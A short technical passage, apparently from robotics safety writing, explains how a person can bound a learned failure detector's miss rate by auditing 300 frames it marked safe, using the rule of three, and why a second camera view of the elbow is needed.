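A person can estimate how many failures a learned U misses by checking frames that it marked safe. If 300 such frames, each from a different episode of the trained policy, contain no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of frames marked safe that are missed failures, which is already half of a 2% limit. The person also needs a view of the elbow, perhaps from a second camera, because collisions hidden from U in the robot's own images would be hidden from the person too.
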